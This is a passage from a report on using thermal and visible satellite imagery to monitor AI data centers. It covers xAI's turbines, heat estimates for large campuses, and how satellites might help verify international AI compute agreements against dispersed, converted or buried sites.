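xAI also brought in gas turbines to generate its own electricity, and in spring 2025 they became the subject of a dispute. Ordinary aerial photographs showed 35 of them. Local officials said that xAI was operating only 15. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Musk’s xAI explores another massive methane gas turbine installation* (2025) reports that thermal images showed nearly all 35 running. A photographer had taken them from an airplane with a handheld thermal camera, according to Gillies, in *Inside the reporting*.

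The law center was campaigning against the turbines, but its evidence was strong. A running gas turbine emits exhaust at several hundred degrees, while an idle one soon cools, so sunlight or new paint is unlikely to make an idle turbine look like a running one. The images show that xAI ran more than 15 turbines at once on at least one occasion, but not how often it ran so many.

In May 2025, the Greater Memphis Chamber announced in *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts from the grid and that about half of the operating turbines would stay until a second substation was ready that autumn. In July the county permitted 15 turbines. (The Federation of American Scientists dates permission for 15 to 2024, but the law center reports that xAI installed the turbines without any permits.) An ordinary photograph was enough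 to check the limit this time, because only 12 turbines were visible in the October image.

Floodlight's *A different set of rules* describes a similar investigation at Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI had parked 27 turbines to power a second data center, Colossus 2. In late January 2026, a reporter flew a thermal drone from a neighbor's backyard and recorded stacks that he told Gillies looked like giant burning candles. After consulting three experts, Floodlight concluded that at least 15 turbines were running. Public records showed that xAI had used 18 since at least November, so the single flight evidently missed some that ran at other times.

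State regulators replied that the turbines were mobile units and needed no permit, but the US Environmental Protection Agency had just restated its policy that such machines do need one. Thermal images could establish that the turbines were running, but not whether the law required a permit for them.

The new thermal satellites should be able to detect turbines like these. If the opening of a stack covers 2 square meters and its metal is 300 °C hotter than the ground, its area times the excess temperature is 600 m²·°C. That is about 24 times the minimum detectable in a HotSat pixel, even with a poor detector.

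### A gigawatt campus and Portsmouth

The largest AI data centers use about as much power as the diffusion plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, once did. The Abilene campus has eight buildings of 147 megawatts each, or about 1,180 megawatts in total. Crusoe, which developed the campus, gives the buildings' total floor area as about 4 million square feet (about 370,000 square meters). The table compares these figures with those given earlier for the enrichment plants.

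| Site | Power | Heat per square meter of building |
|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, usual load | About 1,000 MW | 2,600 W |
| Portsmouth, full capacity | 2,260 MW | 5,900 W |
| Abilene, full capacity | 1,180 MW | 3,200 W |
| Abilene, at 60 to 80 percent of capacity | 710 to 940 MW | 1,900 to 2,500 W |
| Ajman, planned IT power only | 100 MW | 1,000 W |
| Typical centrifuge plant | Varies | 160 W |

Abilene produces about as much heat per square meter as Portsmouth usually did, and more than ten times as much as a centrifuge plant, but its roofs are probably less bright in a thermal image than Portsmouth's were in 1994. Portsmouth's hot compressors stood just under the roof, while a data center's operators keep the halls at a moderate temperature and send the heat outdoors through pipes or ducts.

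If a hall is at 25 °C, the air outside is at 0 °C, and the roof is well insulated, with a U-value of 0.3, about 7.5 watts pass through each square meter of roof, roughly 0.2 percent of the building's heat. In calm air this would make the roof about 0.7 °C warmer, too little to be a reliable sign. On a hot summer day, heat flows in through the roof instead. Because the hall is kept at a constant temperature, like a centrifuge hall, the roof loses the same heat whether the machines are busy or half idle.

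The cooling equipment releases almost all the remaining heat from a much smaller area. At Omaha, 14 fan openings with a combined area of 333 square meters can release 210 megawatts. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) describes measurements of waste heat around data centers in Phoenix. Construction Dive reports that, in the same research, air left the condensers 14 to 25 °F (8 to 14 °C) hotter than the surrounding air. A chiller top that covers 30 square meters and is 10 °C warmer than its surroundings should stand out clearly in an image with 3.5-meter pixels.

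A warm chiller shows that the equipment is working, but its temperature does not give the load in megawatts. A chiller that warms 100 kilograms of air a second by 10 °C removes 1 megawatt of heat. At twice the airflow, a rise of 5 °C removes the same amount. A chiller with a larger load can therefore look cooler than one with a smaller load if its fans run faster. Wet towers add to the difficulty because the heat they lose by evaporation does little to warm any surface.

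### The thermal image of Rockdale

The best-known satellite image of this kind shows a bitcoin mine, a data center whose machines compete to solve numerical puzzles for payment in bitcoin. SatVu released the image, which has a resolution of 3.5 meters, on 17 December 2025. The company gave the location only as Rockdale, Texas, where Riot Platforms runs a 700-megawatt mine. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* explains that the image probably dates from 2023, before HotSat-1 failed.

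SatVu said the image showed heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and made clear which parts of the site were active. This is plausible because such equipment warms up in use. But SatVu did not publish any operating records from the mine with the image, so outsiders could not check whether a unit that looked cold was off.

SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) promises investors proof that a data center has started operating, "often visible days or weeks before public announcements," but gives no example with dates. It also advertises monitoring around the clock "regardless of weather," although thick cloud would block the view. SatVu published this before it launched HotSat-2, whose accuracy at data centers is still unproven.

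A blind test of satellite estimates, which was never possible at Yongbyon, would be simple to arrange for data centers because their owners and grid operators record power use minute by minute.

### Do data centers warm the land around them?

In *The data heat island effect*, Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026) looked for data centers' heat in coarser satellite records, using NASA measurements of land surface temperature from 2004 to 2024 on a grid of 500-meter squares. They chose 8,472 data centers outside dense cities, removed seasonal effects, and compared the temperature at the start of operations with the average of the preceding months. The sites were 2.07 °C warmer on average, and the warming reached 1 °C as far as 4.5 kilometers away.

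The study assumes that waste heat could have this effect but does not separate the effect of waste heat from that of changed land cover. A new data center replaces grass or crops with roofs and pavement, which get much hotter in the sun. Marinoni and colleagues did not compare their sites with warehouses built at the same time, or with places where the land changed but no data center opened.

The data centers' waste heat is far too small to explain the wider warming. Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, writes that most of the data centers in the study were small, around 10 to 20 megawatts. A circle with a radius of 4.5 kilometers covers 64 square kilometers, and keeping that much ground 1 °C warmer in calm air would take about 700 megawatts, even if none of the heat rose or blew away. A 15-megawatt site produces about 2 percent of that.

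Land cover explains the size of the warming at the sites much better. Andy Masley, a blogger who criticized the study, assumes that roofs and pavement are 20 °C warmer than grass on a sunny day. If so, replacing grass with 25,000 square meters of roofs and pavement would raise the average temperature of a 500-meter square by 2 °C. Judge, who works for the Uptime Institute, which serves the data center industry, also thinks that roofs and parking lots are enough to explain the result.

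Neither cause explains why the temperature jumped in the month operations began. Builders lay roofs and pavement earlier, and operators usually add computing load over many months. Masley admits that the jump puzzles him. Errors in the opening dates should also have blurred any real jump.

The reported range is suspicious too, because every site warmed by at least 0.3 °C. Weather alone can make a month a degree or two cooler than its long-term average, so some of the thousands of sites should have cooled. The pattern may come from how the researchers filtered or processed the data.

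The Phoenix measurements are better evidence of waste heat because Arizona State University compared air temperatures upwind and downwind of the data centers. Construction Dive reports that neighborhoods a third of a mile away were 1.3 to 4 °F (0.7 to 2.2 °C) warmer. Sun-heated roofs and parking lots would also warm the downwind air, so the comparison does not fully separate out the condensers' heat. Measuring before dawn would reduce that problem. These were air temperatures, whereas a thermal satellite measures surface temperatures.

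### Load without the purpose

Heat can show that a data center is working, but a watt of electricity produces the same heat whatever the chips are calculating. In a thermal image, 100 megawatts of bitcoin mining could look the same as 100 megawatts of AI training if the cooling equipment were similar. An analyst has to tell them apart by other means, such as company records or the site's layout. Bitcoin mines, for example, seldom have long rows of backup generators, because their owners can tolerate power outages.

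Power also does not reliably rank data centers by computing capacity. Amazon's New Carlisle site has about 10 percent more IT power than xAI's Colossus 2, but Epoch AI estimates that its capacity is 26 percent lower, at 818,000 H100-equivalents against 1,112,000. Even a perfect measurement of the heat from both sites would therefore wrongly rank New Carlisle higher. Amazon uses its own Trainium chips, while xAI mainly uses Nvidia's.

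It is harder still to tell whether AI chips are training a new model or answering users' questions. Changes in load might offer a clue, since a long training run can keep thousands of chips busy day and night, while demand from users tends to fall when they are asleep. According to SatNews, SatVu plans to have ten or more satellites within two to three years and to observe important sites up to 20 times a day. In clear weather, that would be often enough to notice a large daily rise and fall. But an operator can fill the quiet hours with other jobs, including training, which would keep the load level even if the site spends most of the day serving users.

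## Finding undeclared data centers under an AI agreement

Epoch AI usually starts with a site that a company, a newspaper or a local government has already named. Its *AI Data Centers* list covered 75 sites on 4 August 2026 but is incomplete, and the group adds more sites as it verifies them. 404 Media quotes the group as expecting some sites to be too obscure to appear in any news report, rumor or database. A government secretly breaking an international AI agreement would try to keep its data center out of all these sources.

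Several research groups have drafted agreements of this kind or worked out how states could check them. Some of the agreements would cap the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer may use to train a model, because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable systems. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that six include satellites.

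### What the proposals ask of satellites

Wasil, Reed and colleagues gave an early and fairly optimistic account in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). They note that a country can use satellites without the other side's permission, and say that visible images could show specialized cooling units and the movement of computing equipment. They call infrared imaging "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centers because the heat from the chips is difficult to mask. They also suggest searching the images with machine learning and adopting rules against interfering with each other's monitoring, like those in the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow.

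The same paper lists underground construction and concealed cooling as ways to evade satellites. A data center inevitably produces heat, but its owner has some choice about where the heat comes out. Since a well-insulated hall barely warms its roof, an infrared search would have to find the cooling equipment.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) include visible and infrared satellites among their methods, but warn that AI data centers look much like other data centers. They think a search for secret sites is "unlikely to be the load-bearing part" of any system, and would rather track AI chips from the factory onward. They say a search might work if the agreement covered only sites with more than 50,000 AI chips.

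Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give satellites a smaller role still. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations without the others. The layers are security features inside chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to chips, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Satellite images appear on a separate list of 15 supplements, which the report considers too narrow or too easy to evade to serve as a layer. (Intelligence agencies would presumably use their own satellites anyway.)

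### Telling AI sites from other buildings

Visible-light images are most useful during construction, when a large site needs cleared land, foundations and a substation. The Federation of American Scientists says that pictures of an unfinished hall may show where the rows of computers will go. It recommends that international organizations consider satellite images as one way to check compliance with future AI agreements. But it doubts that analysts could find even very large data centers without already knowing their locations, because the buildings may be too generic.

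Cost is another obstacle for independent groups. The federation puts the price of commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At $15, imaging all of China's 9.6 million square kilometers once would cost about $144 million. Searching only industrial areas would cost far less, and governments with their own satellites would not pay these prices.

Cooling equipment and rows of backup generators help analysts distinguish data centers from other industrial sites in the images. Almost nothing visible helps them tell which data centers are used for AI, because ordinary ones have the same equipment. Some AI chips need liquid cooling, which might look different from outside, but Scher and Thiergart expect that a determined state could hide the difference.

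Scher and Thiergart suggest that a steady temperature day and night might help identify a data center. An office building cools when its staff go home, while a computer hall may run at nearly the same load all night. HotSat-2 passes over by day and by night, so it could compare a building's temperature at both times. However, many other places use power just as steadily. Koopmanschap and Barten list cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated buildings, telephone exchanges and factories with continuous processes. They cite a US government count of 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each.

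Checking for steady heat could therefore rule out many offices and warehouses, but not the buildings most likely to be confused with an AI data center. It could also miss an AI data center whose load rises and falls with user demand.

### Searching by machine

The most relevant test of an automated search used an image classifier that Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, released in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed four with capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. They cite this as evidence that satellites can reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts, but acknowledge that the figure rests on one analysis.

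That result is encouraging for large sites, but it measures only how often the program recognized a data center. A search of a whole country depends at least as much on how often the program mistakes an ordinary factory for one. Another 2026 study, by the Federation of American Scientists, calls automated detection "primarily conceptual at present" because it would need a great many training images and a way to exclude similar industrial sites.

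Simpler tools for detecting construction already exist. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* announced a training session in February 2026 on free software for this purpose. An example in the slides (Center for Progressive Reform, 2026) retrieves European satellite images of a 6-kilometer-wide square of North Carolina from two dates a year apart. The images can reveal newly cleared land but not the fans on a cooling tower. Covering China this way would take about 270,000 squares, and someone would still have to work out what was being built at each site.

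Tearline's *Tracking the Industrial Growth of Modern China with High-Resolution Panchromatic Imagery* tests deep learning on sharper images. It aims to estimate how much industrial sites have developed over time, which is easier than finding a few disguised sites.

### How many buildings inspectors would have to visit

Even an accurate program for finding hidden data centers in photographs would produce mostly false alarms if violations were rare. A country might have 20,000 industrial buildings large enough to hold a 10-megawatt data center, 10 of which secretly contain one. A program that flagged 90 percent of the hidden data centers and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the other buildings would produce 9 correct alarms and about 200 false ones.

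Analysts could then check the flagged buildings for steady heat and, if they had the utility's records, for steady electricity use. In the table, each check keeps 90 percent of the remaining hidden data centers. A quarter of the falsely flagged buildings have steady heat, and a tenth of those also have steady electricity use. All these rates are invented for illustration.

| Stage | Hidden data centers remaining | Other buildings remaining | Share that are violations |
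|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 10 | 19,990 | 0.05 percent |
| Flagged in photographs | 9 | 200 | 4 percent |
| Steady heat as well | 8 | 50 | 14 percent |
| Steady electricity use as well | 7 | 5 | 59 percent |

The extra checks reduce the number of visits from 209 to 12. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed 18 inspections a year. At that rate, inspectors would need almost 12 years to visit 209 buildings but could visit 12 within one year. However, the extra checks would also cause them to miss three hidden data centers instead of one.

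The example is still too favorable because it leaves out ordinary data centers, which would pass all three checks about as often as hidden ones. If the country had 300 ordinary ones, about 220 would remain on the list, and the inspections would again take more than a decade.

A figure of 300 data centers is plausible for a large country. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide and think it is probably too low. According to Bordelon, a librarian at Princeton University, one commercial database now lists more than 13,000 data centers of all sizes. The government could declare its ordinary data centers in advance, but inspectors would still have to check that they held no AI chips. Scher and Thiergart expect resistance to this because some of these data centers run classified government networks.

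### What size of site matters

Small data centers are harder to find mainly because they use the same cooling equipment as other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten compare data centers of three sizes, measured in H100-equivalents, a thousand of which draw roughly one megawatt.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
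| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | Ordinary commercial buildings |

The largest of these data centers would fit into about 2,000 square meters, and the smallest would fit in a shipping container. Among American commercial buildings, 43 percent of those larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with only 3 percent of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a small hall is therefore unusual.

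Whether a 10-megawatt detection limit is good enough depends on what the agreement forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a 2025 draft by Scher and others limits a training run to 10²⁴ FLOP, a proposal by Al Ramiah and others to 10²⁵, and two more, by Miotti and others and by Aguirre, to 10²⁷. An H100 chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ of the relevant operations a second. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that rate, each chip performs about 1.3 × 10²² operations in a year.

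| Limit on a training run | H100s needed to exceed it in a year | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 80 | 0.08 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 800 | 0.8 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 80,000 | 80 MW |

Satellites could help enforce the highest limit. To exceed it within a year, a single site would have to be several times larger than the smallest ones Clymer's classifier reliably found. Satellites would be almost useless for finding a site just large enough to break the lowest limit. The 2025 draft with the lowest limit includes satellites, but it would also monitor groups of as few as 16 H100s, which fit in two servers.

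Progress in AI could force states to lower a limit they had already agreed on. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that each year, training a model of the same ability takes about a third as much computation, and chips perform about 1.6 times as many operations per watt. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of nearly five a year. A model that required a 100-megawatt site would need about 4 megawatts two years later. An agreement that restricted research and new chips would slow this progress, but probably wouldn't stop it.

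### Dispersed, converted and buried sites

Supporters of satellite monitoring argue that nobody could hide the largest AI data centers, because they cover too much ground and use too much power. This seems right for a new gigawatt campus. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding even 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, though they do not rule it out.

The argument is weaker if a government can spread one training run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each. Each site would use about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which is below the 10-megawatt limit. Training across distant sites is less efficient, but they expect a state could afford the extra cost.

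Dispersal also gives monitors more chances to find a site. If each of 20 sites had an independent 10 percent chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one would be 88 percent. But the sites would probably share a design, so a disguise that worked at one might work at all of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) advocates an international agreement to restrict AI development. Its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a combination of methods would make such an operation highly unlikely to stay secret, but this gives little support to satellites by themselves.

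Converting an existing factory into a data center skips construction, the stage that satellites observe best, because the building and its power supply are already there. If the factory shares a site with other industry, its neighbors' heat and traffic also make its own less noticeable. Analysts had the same problem at Kangson, where the building's exterior fitted more than one explanation.

Burial would probably hide a large data center less well than a centrifuge plant. A 10-megawatt data center must remove 50 times as much heat as Habib's 200-kilowatt plant, and a 100-megawatt one must remove 500 times as much. The digging would also leave spoil, though the site would still be difficult to find if the excavation looked like ordinary mining.

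Underwater data centers have probably received more attention than they deserve. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, find that the heat from one would rarely be detectable at the sea surface. Satellites would be more likely to detect its construction, because the work requires specialized shipyards and cable-laying ships, and only about 60 such ships exist.

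Maintenance could also expose an underwater site. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Not every interruption needs a technician, but Teague and colleagues think an underwater operator would need either frequent access or a lot of spare equipment. They consider underground sites and disguised industrial buildings more likely.

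### Why the proposals combine images with other records

Power records can narrow a search to buildings that use a lot of electricity at a steady rate. Outsiders usually need the utility's cooperation to get these records, and a government that was breaking the agreement could withhold or falsify them. As the inspection example shows, neither heat nor electricity use distinguishes an AI data center from an ordinary one. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track the chips inside because those do differ between the two. Fewer than 20 factories make the advanced chips.

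Chip records and satellite images are useful at different scales. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. They think researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. A million chips would need at least a gigawatt of power, so this is a very loose limit on what someone could hide. Satellite images would be the better evidence at that scale, but a sales record or an informant would be more useful for finding a few thousand missing chips.

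Trying to hide a data center from satellites can also create other evidence. Baker and colleagues point out that a government building one underwater might have to hire one of the few companies with experience, whose employees could disclose the project. An underground site would take more money and workers than an ordinary one. Satellite monitoring is therefore worth continuing even if the images rarely reveal anything.

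An image of a suspicious building is mainly useful if someone can go inside. Wasil and colleagues suggest copying the chemical weapons treaty, which lets members request short-notice inspections. Without that right, a suspicious building could remain unexplained for years, as has happened in North Korea. The IAEA already combines images with declarations and visits, but it had decades to build its inspection system and reportedly does not search whole countries speculatively. An AI agreement that relied on finding undeclared sites would have to give its inspectors more freedom to search than the IAEA has.

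Chip tracking would make the search easier. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip went to a monitored site, inspectors would only have to look for chips made before the agreement began. The hidden stock could not grow, though better training methods would still let its owner do more with it each year.
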